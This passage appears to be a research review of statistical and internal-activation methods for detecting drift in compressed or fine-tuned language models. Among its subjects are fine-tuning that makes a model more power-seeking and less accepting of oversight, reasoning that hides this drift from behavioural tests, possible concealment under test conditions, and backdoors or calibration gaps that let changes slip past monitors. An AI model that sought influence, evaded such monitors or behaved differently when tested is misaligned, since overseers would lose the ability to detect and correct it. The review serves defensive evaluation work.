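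Margins, the gaps between the model's two most probable options, explain much of this. Dutta and colleagues measured them in probability, not log probability. For the 70B chat model, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. The 4-bit bitsandbytes version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

Of every 100 questions, 3.2 went from right to wrong, 2.4 from wrong to right, and 2.4 from one wrong answer to another. About half of the wrong answers that changed therefore became right, compared with the third expected if they had moved to another option at random. The remaining options are not equally likely, and the right one is often nearly as likely as the option chosen.

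To check whether flips matter outside exams, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. Compression lowered the 70B chat model's average score from 7.43 out of ten to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the method. But these grades are noisy. The 8-bit GPTQ version flipped only 0.26% of exam answers but scored 0.21 points lower, and two compressed versions of the 13B model scored about 0.3 points higher than the original.

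The researchers also read the 70B model's replies and found problems with the compressed versions on about 30 questions. For example, when a user asked for phone ratings as letter grades, the 4-bit version turned 8.2 into a B and 8.0 into a B+. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was subjective. They marked the original model's answer about a satellite's orbit as correct, although its explanation contradicts itself.

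Later work found the same pattern in other models. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) measured the share of questions that both the original and the compressed model answered correctly. If each model is 60% accurate, this share can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. In four models stored at precisions from 8 down to 2 bits, they found that behaviour usually shifted even when accuracy and perplexity held steady.

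Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original on a particular test. The median flip rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but some answers still flipped in 128 of those.

### Paired tests on individual questions

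In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a null test, which Dutta and colleagues had not done, and found that answers also flip without compression. They propose a test, based on Quinn McNemar's 1947 test, for whether the flips add up to a real loss of accuracy.

Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the original answers correctly, and $c$ the number that only the compressed model answers correctly. If the two models are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of seeing at least $b$ losses by chance is then

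$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

With 60 losses and 55 gains, $p$ is about 0.35, so the result is not evidence of a drop in accuracy. With 258 losses and 110 gains, as in the small reward model that Shewale and colleagues damaged with a cruder 4-bit method, $p$ is far below one in a billion. The test excludes questions on which the models agree, which makes it more sensitive than comparing two accuracy scores as if they came from different sets of questions.

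Kübler and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. FP8 is a number format with 8 bits.

| Version | Accuracy change (points) | Flips | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | +0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Original, different GPU | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights | −0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 |
| FP8 weights and activations | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
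| FP8 attention and stored keys and values | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.6% | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two FP8 versions had almost the same flip rate, but only one lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the flip rate is a poor sign of damage. It can still reveal drift, though. A rate of 8.7% is three times the highest rate they saw in any uncompressed set-up, so the FP8 version that kept its accuracy had changed its behaviour too.

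Some larger models also scored lower after compression. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.61 points, a clearly significant drop, although only 4.2% of its answers flipped. A 4-bit version fell from 57% to 18%, but the same file did much better in other software, so the cause was probably a bug in the serving program.

### Compression that changes little

Many of the measured accuracy losses are close to zero, and some are measured precisely enough to rule out a sizeable loss. For the FP8 version of the 8B model that showed no accuracy loss, Kübler and colleagues report a standard error of 0.19 points, which rules out an average loss of more than about a third of a point on these benchmarks. The version with 8-bit weights also showed no overall loss, but two other tests that combined the benchmarks differently found signs of a possible loss on some benchmarks ($p$ about 0.01).

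Newer compressed models also tend to be closer to their originals. In Singh's collection, the median flip rate was 13.7% for volunteer-made quantised versions of models from around 2023, and 4.8% for more recent versions from one company. The models also differed, so better methods may not explain the whole improvement. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B solved exactly the same share of programming tasks as the original, both with one attempt per task and with ten.

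Failing to find a difference is weak evidence if the test was small. Singh calculates how many questions are needed to show that two models' accuracies differ by less than a chosen tolerance $m$:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $d$ is the share of answers that flip. The two constants set a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero. With $d$ = 0.12 and a tolerance of two points, $n$ is 1,855. A tolerance of one point makes $n$ four times as large. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none was based on a tolerance set in advance.

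Helcig and colleagues distinguish two standards for calling compression "statistically lossless". The looser one requires benchmark accuracy to stay within the original model's range across runs when it samples its answers. Some models met this standard with an average of 3.3 bits per weight. The stricter one requires the average total variation distance between the original and compressed models' next-token distributions to be at most 0.01, which took 5 to 6 bits. A model stored in about 4 bits can therefore meet the looser standard even though its next-token distributions differ measurably from the original's.

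How software reads the answers can also affect whether drift appears in the results. *ACE-Compression* scored Qwen2.5-7B with a strict rule about answer format and with a flexible one. Quantizing the model to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its score from 76.0% to 72.3% under the flexible rule, but from 33.5% to 16.9% under the strict one. Much of the drift was apparently in how the model presented its answers. A person might ignore such a change, but it could break a program that reads the answers.

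### Languages, groups and rare cases

An average can also hide losses that mainly affect some users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two studies whose findings on language seem to conflict. Marchisio and colleagues (2024) found that quantisation harmed languages with non-Latin scripts most, and that automatic measures understated the harm compared with human ratings. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) used only automatic benchmarks and found no significant effect across languages in Llama-3.3-70B.

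Kaplan thinks both can be right, because a model with 70 billion weights tolerates 4 bits better than a small one and because automatic measures may miss the damage. Kaplan's own tests of a 7B model fit this view. They found no special loss in Chinese at 4 bits, but at 3 bits the loss was larger in Chinese than in English prose. The null result is still useful to people who run that large model, but it doesn't show that smaller models are safe for speakers of every language.

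Compression also seems to affect rare cases more. Hooker and colleagues found that, in a collection of celebrity photos, uncommon attributes were over-represented among the images that networks classified differently after compression. Pruned networks were also less accurate than unpruned ones on degraded images. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy relative to the unpruned network fell by 40% on images with one kind of camera noise, but by only 8% on images with altered brightness.

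Measuring social bias is harder because someone has to judge what each answer implies. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses two AI judges to decide whether a quantised model's answers endorse or reject a biased statement, and checks the judges against human labels for 80 answers. The study had generated some answers with a different software version from the baseline, and the effect of this difference could be mistaken for an effect of compression. It repeated those runs with matching software, and under one judge every estimate stayed within its original margin of error.

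Refusals should be tested separately, because the benchmarks that Dutta, Kübler and Singh used measure knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. A compressed model could match its original on all of them and still comply with more harmful requests. The noise experiments give some reason for concern, since a Mistral model stopped refusing at a noise level that left its general knowledge intact. But rounding errors differ from random noise, so that result cannot be used to predict the effect of a particular 4-bit format.

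### Are flips between near ties harmless?

If a model gave two answers almost equal probability, it hardly seems to matter which one it gives after compression. There is good evidence that many flips are of this kind. Kübler and colleagues ran an uncompressed model ten times on a large exam with mild random sampling. Its score varied between runs on just over half of the questions, and these questions contained 86% of the flips that 4-bit quantisation later caused.

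The argument weakens with heavier compression. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared an 8-bit copy of a 0.6-billion-weight model to copies with fewer bits. The 6-bit copy's probabilities differed most where the 8-bit copy was uncertain (a rank correlation of 0.41). At 3 bits the relation reversed (−0.41), and the probabilities differed most where the 8-bit copy was confident. Helcig and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 4-bit grids. Centring the grid on zero caused more token flips at every level of certainty, with the largest increase, up to threefold, where the original model was most certain.

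Kaplan found that a model's certainty about a token predicts whether the token will change, but hardly predicts how much the change will affect the quality of the text.

A flip also differs from ordinary sampling noise. With sampling, someone who asks the original model a borderline question several times may get both answers and notice the uncertainty. Under greedy decoding, a compressed model will usually give every user the same new answer every time.

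## Telling a real shift from a model's own variability

A model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a difference between two models is evidence of drift only if it is larger than chance would produce. Other experimental sciences have long had methods for estimating the effects of chance, but researchers often publish a language model's score without a margin of error.

Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University applied several of these methods in two studies in 2026. The first, in September, measured how compression and other ways of saving computing time affect the quality of a model's answers. In October, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) examined whether further training makes models more self-interested, less accepting of human oversight or more willing to help with harmful requests.

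### Sources of noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. A score then varies for two reasons. The sample may contain unusually easy or hard questions, and the model may happen to answer them well or badly. With $n$ questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

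Here $x$ is a question's average score over many attempts, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between attempts at that question. Asking each question several times reduces only the $\sigma^2$ term. If the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. Asking each question four times then halves the total variance, but more repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

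Miller advises against using greedy decoding to remove the variation between attempts. In a true-or-false test with the same spread of success rates, greedy decoding turns each rate into either 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions to 1/4, so the total variance is no smaller than with one sampled answer per question. Greedy decoding can also change the average score.

A paired test, such as the one that Kübler and colleagues applied to compressed models, removes much of the variation between questions. For models A and B, the variance of the difference in average scores is

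$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when both models tend to get the same questions wrong, as a model and its altered copy usually do. Suppose again that damage turns 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right. If the two accuracy scores are treated as unrelated samples, their difference has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 2.1 points. Pairing the scores by question reduces it to 1.1 points. An unpaired comparison would need almost four times as many questions to reach the same precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

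Questions that resemble each other provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 when treating every question as independent. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

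Paraphrases cause the same problem. In October, Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. To calculate margins of error, Kaplan resampled the 30 questions 10,000 times, keeping the six wordings of each question together. Treating all the replies as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

### Null tests and positive controls

A null test compares two samples from the same model, so any measured difference between them is noise. In September, Kaplan sampled Qwen2.5-7B twice on 220 prompts, and the average ratings differed by 0.05 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

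In October, Kaplan ran null tests on 40 combinations of model and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two samples in each test typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a change of that size in one comparison is weak evidence of a real shift. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for such false alarms across all the comparisons.

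A null test covers only the sources of noise that differ between its two samples. For example, a test on one server cannot reveal differences between servers. When Kaplan reran the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B on another server, the model's self-interest score changed by 2.8 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Most of the change disappeared when Kaplan left out replies that took no position.

Faulty software can also produce apparent drift. In September, Kaplan checked for this with a strict form of speculative decoding, which gives each token the same probability as the main model would, apart from rounding, so any measured difference must come from noise, rounding or a software fault. The check exposed two bugs in Kaplan's code. It still showed a difference of −0.14 points on Llama-3.1-8B (95% interval −0.27 to −0.01), which Kaplan could not explain.

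A method that always reported zero would pass every null test, so researchers also need a positive control, a change with a known effect. In September, Kaplan used two versions of early exit, which skips a model's later layers, because they had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. In the new tests, the same version lost more, but both losses were larger, at 1.07 and 1.67 points. Kaplan attributes the increase to harder problems and to sampling, since the earlier tests had used greedy decoding. In October, the positive control was fine-tuning on harmful advice.

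### "No change found" and "no change larger than X"

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would catch at a stated rate, usually 80%. At the usual 5% threshold, researchers report a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true change must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero:

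$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

In the example with 1,000 paired questions, the smallest detectable loss is 3.0 points. Detecting a loss of half a point would take about 36 times as many questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

The smallest detectable drift also depends on how consistently a model answers. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, and Kaplan could detect a drift as small as about 3 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave the desired answer only about 63% of the time, and the smallest drift Kaplan could detect with the same questions was roughly 8 to 11 points. For harmful requests, with 35 questions and no paraphrases, the minimum was between 11 and 23 points.

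Detecting a change in very rare behaviour takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Thousands of replies to the same eight questions would not be enough, because replies to the same question are not independent of each other.

Researchers use an equivalence test to show that a model has not changed by more than a chosen tolerance. The test checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that tolerance. The interval is 90% because the method tests separately for a rise and a fall larger than the tolerance, each at the 5% level.

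Two of Kaplan's October comparisons found no detectable change in self-interest, but only one of them rules out a change of 5 points or more. For Qwen3.5-9B trained on 75% harmful advice, with reasoning on, the 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, it ran from −8.6 to +4.2, so self-interest could have fallen by more than 8 points.

A change can also be detectable but too small to matter. The unexplained difference of −0.14 points on Llama was statistically significant, but its whole confidence interval lay within the equivalence limit of ±0.3 points that Kaplan had set before the September run. That limit is more convincing than the October limits, which Kaplan calculated after the experiments.

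### The quality of compressed models' answers

The 220 prompts in the September study asked for explanations in English or Chinese, short Python functions, and solutions to arithmetic word problems and to harder mathematics and programming problems. Claude Sonnet 5, another language model, rated each answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (complete and correct). An altered model's score was its rating minus the average rating of two answers sampled from the original model.

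Storing the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in 4 bits changed the average rating by +0.01 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.12), so the 4-bit copy was equivalent to the original within 0.3 points. The results for each kind of prompt are less precise. The change for Chinese prompts, −0.16, was not significant, but its interval (−0.42 to +0.10) does not rule out a loss larger than 0.3 points.

Storing the weights in 3 bits did more damage, as did early exit. For early exit, Kaplan ran only the first 15 of Qwen's 28 layers for each new token, estimated what the other layers would have stored for later tokens, and replaced these estimates with exact values every 16 tokens.

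| Prompts | Qwen, 3-bit | Llama, 3-bit | Qwen, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| English explanations | −0.46 | −1.49 | −0.69 |
| Python functions | −0.84 | −3.11 | −1.02 |
| Chinese explanations | −0.91 | −2.02 | −0.66 |
| Hard problems | −1.11 | −1.86 | −2.54 |
| All 220 prompts | −0.70 | −1.84 | −1.07 |

The small losses in arithmetic show little, because nearly all of the original models' answers already had the top rating. The 3-bit results may also be specific to the quantization method, which used no sample text. Kaplan notes that methods that use sample text, such as GPTQ and AWQ, might do better.

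Kaplan could also check the mathematics and programming answers automatically. Two samples from the original Qwen solved 19 and 15 of 27 hard mathematics problems, so a difference of four could be noise. The early-exit version solved 6, which was a much larger drop. The 4-bit copy solved 18 and the 3-bit copy 12. In programming, the two samples from the original passed all the tests on 8 and 7 of 13 problems, while the early-exit version did so on none.

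As in the null test by Kübler and colleagues, answers flipped without any compression. On 9 of the 40 hard problems, one of the original model's two samples was right and the other wrong. The 4-bit copy and the first sample differed in this way on only 5. Without the second sample, a researcher might have blamed those five flips on compression.

Differences in token probabilities poorly predicted the loss of quality. The 3-bit Qwen had a larger total variation on English explanations than on hard problems, but lost less than half as much quality on the explanations. In an earlier test, Qwen was almost equally certain about digits and punctuation marks, but replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a punctuation mark.

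### Drift that reasoning masks

Qwen3.5-9B, like some other models, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can switch this off. In October, Kaplan fine-tuned the model on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan used a copy fine-tuned only on correct answers as the reference, so that differences would reflect the harmful content and not fine-tuning in general.

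Kaplan then asked the self-interest questions, which test whether a model declines resources, access or influence that its task does not require. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, classified the replies. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of replies in which the model declined. It also gives an internal reading, which measures how far the model's activations moved in a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement at the highest dose.

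| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift with reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drift at any dose up to 75%, but the same weights drifted by 30 points at the 75% dose with reasoning off. At that dose, the model also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, drifted by 19 points on self-interest at the same dose.

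The internal reading agreed with the answers that the model gave without reasoning. At the 75% dose, both had reached 71% of their final change. At the 50% dose, the reading had reached 49% and the answers 35%, but this gap may be noise, because readings from two training runs with different seeds differed by 16% of the full movement. A change in the reading was not enough to show harm, because training on correct advice had moved it about twice as far as the harmful content later did, without making the answers more self-interested.

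Very little reasoning was enough to mask most of the drift. In another experiment at the 75% dose, Kaplan cut off the reasoning after 256 tokens, often before the model had finished, and the drift fell from 20.9 points to 4.7. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, or with one sentence repeated, also seemed to mask some of the drift, which fell from 22.9 points to about 15, though this result is less certain.

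One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence over the answer. At the 75% dose, the reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so Kaplan found little sign that the model was reasoning selfishly and then writing an innocent reply. Reasoning also brings every version close to the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences and may explain part of the effect, but Kaplan argues that this cannot account for a drift of 30 points.

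How Kaplan handled unfinished replies also affected how complete the masking looked. In the main experiment, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked the model again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of 4.4 points was detectable at the 75% dose.

A single overall score could have hidden even the strongest effect. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, the model trained entirely on harmful answers showed no detectable change in its combined score for seven kinds of behaviour (−2.6 points, interval −8.2 to +2.4), although its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study because choosing a behaviour for its large effect tends to exaggerate the estimate of that effect.

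The study covers two small models, and most doses had only one training run. Two AI judges also rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test, and a model might behave differently with real users. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than the other answers, but this does not rule out deliberate concealment. Kaplan did not test quantisation, random noise or hardware faults, so the study does not show whether reasoning would mask their effects. Someone checking a reasoning model for drift should still test it with reasoning both on and off, because a pass in one setting may not carry over to the other.

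### Comparing many answers to one prompt

Kaplan's method averages over many questions. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test that can work with a single prompt. It needs no access to the model's weights and no correct answers, and it works as follows:

1. The researcher samples $k$ answers from the original model and $k$ from the changed one.
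2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so that software can calculate how similar any two answers are.
3. The software compares the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and changed answers. It summarises the difference in one number, $T$, usually the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence with an upper limit.
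4. It shuffles all $2k$ answers into two random groups, recalculates $T$, and repeats this $B$ times.

If the models are the same, the true grouping is no different from a random one, and $T$ should not stand out. The probability of a value at least as large by chance is

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with at least as large a } T}{1+B}$$

If 3 out of 999 shuffles give a value as large as the real one, $p$ is 0.004. At a 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% for any number of answers, as long as the answers are independent samples. But if 100 prompts are each tested this way, at least one false alarm is almost certain. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0005, and collecting more answers to make up for the lost sensitivity. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect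 half as large takes about four times as many.

Most of the experiments changed the prompt instead of the model. They asked a medical question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". GPT-4's answers changed significantly for none of the four medical roles and two of the four other roles. $T$ was about 0.2 even for the medical roles, so its size is hard to interpret without the shuffled comparison. Only two of the other models tested differed significantly from GPT-4 on the same prompt. The rest were also different models, so the lack of a significant difference here does not show that the model is the same.

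The results depended on the embedding model. In one set of tests, three of the eight roles had a significant effect with the usual embedding model, while all eight did with each of three alternatives, although the effects of the medical roles were small. The extra detections may be real, since an instruction to act as a doctor may well change the wording slightly. But someone who uses the test to look for drift needs to know which differences the embedding model is sensitive to. The test detected no effect of any role when the prompts were 800 or 900 tokens long.

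### An audit that can stop early

Someone who monitors a model may want to check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is clear. Ordinary tests do not allow this, because every look is another chance of a false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a method based on betting.

The test sends each new prompt to both models, and a scoring program rates both answers for some behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the models' scores follow different distributions. If the scores are $b$ for the original and $b'$ for the changed model, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

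$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the original, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the true difference is within this tolerance, the gambler's wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the auditor checks. The test therefore reports a change when wealth reaches 20. With a tolerance of zero and a gain of 10% on every prompt, that would take 32 prompts.

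Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even in the Llama 3 versions closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When it compared an unchanged model with itself, its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

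The researchers also ran the conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test every time a new batch arrived. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test never exceeded 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, the difference is only one or two alarms, so the mathematical guarantee is much stronger evidence than the experiment.

Choosing the tolerance is harder, because one based on an apparently harmless variation can hide a substantial difference. In a translation test, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test usually detected the difference between Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B, a better translator, within 100 prompts. With larger models, adding examples made a much bigger difference, so the tolerance was about eight times as high. The test then detected no difference between Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B in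 up to 600 prompts, although their scores on a standard measure of translation quality were 0.079 and 0.123.

The test also needs a program that can score the behaviour of interest. Random errors in the scores slow the test but don't invalidate it. Richter and colleagues warn that the test may miss very isolated changes, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers), because ordinary prompts may never reveal them.

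### Which errors of an AI judge cancel out

Many drift studies use a language model as a judge because people cannot read thousands of answers. Kaplan argues that the judge need not be more capable than the models it rates, since any bias that stays the same before and after a change cancels out. In September, for example, a second judge gave ratings that were 0.36 points lower on average but ranked the altered models in the same order.

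For judges that accept or reject answers, simple arithmetic shows when this works. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes judges by two rates: sensitivity $s_1$, the share of good answers that they accept, and specificity $s_0$, the share of bad answers that they reject. If the true share of good answers is $\theta$, then

$$\text{measured share} = (1-s_0) + (s_1+s_0-1)\,\theta$$

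When we compare two models, the constant $1-s_0$ cancels, but the factor multiplying $\theta$ remains. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which makes the factor 0.85. A true fall of 10 points then appears as a fall of 8.5. A judge that accepted every answer would have a factor of zero and could never detect a change.

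The judge's errors do not cancel if they differ between the two models. Suppose that 90% of answers are good both before and after a change, but the changed model writes more tersely and the judge now accepts 80% of its good answers, fewer than before. The measured share of good answers falls from 81.5% to 72.5%, which looks like a 9-point drop in quality. Asking more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

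*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. If damage makes a model weaker, this bias could increase and hide part of the loss of accuracy.

A null test cannot reveal this problem because both samples come from the same model, so the judge's error rates are the same by design. Kaplan nevertheless presents the null results as evidence that a judge's biases cancel. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparing two models with a judge is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that works for one model may not work for the other. A more direct check is to have people label a sample of answers from each model.

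In Kaplan's October study, the judge was tested on published medical answers and labelled every correct one safe, but it identified only 77% of the harmful ones. When the Qwen model trained entirely on harmful advice answered with reasoning off, the judge labelled 54% of its answers harmful. If the judge was equally accurate on these answers, about 70% of them were harmful.

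## Detecting drift from inside the model

Behavioural tests need many questions and a reliable judge, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. People with access to a model's activations can also measure how far the activations have moved, or ask the model whether something has disturbed them.

### Trait directions

Researchers often find that a trait such as harmlessness corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. To find it, they run a model on the same questions under two opposite kinds of system prompt and subtract one average activation from the other. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, also scale the difference to a length of one:

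$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}\|}$$

For harmlessness, $\bar h^{+}$ is the average activation under prompts such as "You are a safe, responsible AI", and $\bar h^{-}$ is the average under prompts such as "You have no safety constraints". Each average covers 150 activations (five system prompts with 30 questions each), taken from one layer at the last token before the reply.

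To measure movement along the direction, Nghiem and colleagues run the original and changed models on 115 neutral prompts and average the activations at the same layer. The movement is

$$\Delta s = \big(\bar h_{\text{changed}}-\bar h_{\text{original}}\big)\cdot d$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages under the two kinds of prompt were (4, 3) and (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $d$ is (0.6, 0.8). If training moves the average activation on neutral prompts from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5), the score falls from 2.0 to 1.0, away from harmlessness. A move from (2, 1) to (2.8, 0.4) would leave the score at 2.0, because the change is perpendicular to $d$.

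Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are also differences between average activations, but these activations come from the model's responses. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract a persona vector automatically from a written description of a trait. Developers can then use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait.

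Nghiem and colleagues used seven directions to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The directions were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and saved a copy every ten steps. Using four training sets, one of them harmless mathematics problems, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the share of misaligned answers from movement along the seven directions. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted share exceeded 6%.

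They then tested the monitor on three training sets that were new to it, including risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. Of the 468 saved copies, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous copies missed | False alarms among safe copies |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
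| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Detection accuracy depended on both the choice of directions and the statistical model. Seven directions for traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous copies, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. With a simple linear model, the seven trait directions missed 16.6% of the dangerous copies and raised false alarms for 21.1% of the safe ones.

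The monitor rarely raised the alarm before the model's behaviour changed. Of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint as the change in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Its advantage is that reading activations takes much less compute than generating and judging answers at every step.

The low error rates also depend on calibration with similar models and data. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous copy, and recalibration on the larger model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration did not make it reliable. Nghiem and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, so the error rates may not apply to quantisation or hardware faults. They also did not test deliberately hidden backdoors, for which researchers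 have developed other checks on activations.

### Geometric stability

A monitor based on trait directions can miss a change in a direction that nobody chose to measure. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, uses no chosen directions and instead compares how the original and changed models arrange the same prompts relative to one another. The method takes one vector per prompt from the last layer, averaged over the tokens, and calculates the distance between every pair of vectors. With 50 prompts there are 1,225 pairs. Drift is then

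$$1-\rho\big(D_{\text{original}},\,D_{\text{changed}}\big)$$

where each $D$ is a list of distances and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on their order.

For example, suppose three prompts are about cats, dogs and tax. In the original model, the distances are 0.1 for cats and dogs, 0.6 for cats and tax, and 0.7 for dogs and tax. In the changed model, they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Cats and dogs are still the closest pair, but the other two pairs have swapped ranks, so $\rho$ and the drift are both 0.5. If the change had doubled every distance, the drift would be zero.

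Raju applied noise, quantisation and small weight changes to 16 language models with up to 7 billion weights. Average drift rose from 0.05 at a noise level of 0.05 to 0.36 at 0.2 and 0.72 at 0.5. Quantisation caused much less drift. The paper's tables give 0.021 at 8 bits and 0.062 at 4 bits, though its main text gives 0.007 and 0.036.

Raju also compared the method with two established measures. CKA, the most widely used, mainly reflects the strongest patterns in the activations. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after one set of vectors is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. As noise increased in 26 models that convert sentences to vectors, all three measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.94.

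With an alarm threshold of 5% drift, Raju's measure reached the threshold at a lower noise level than CKA in 19 of 26 models and at the same level in the other seven. Some of this lead may come from using the same threshold for both, since Raju's measure usually gives a larger number than CKA for the same change. In a test on small weight changes that considered all possible thresholds, the two measures scored 0.990 and 0.987, where 1 is perfect.

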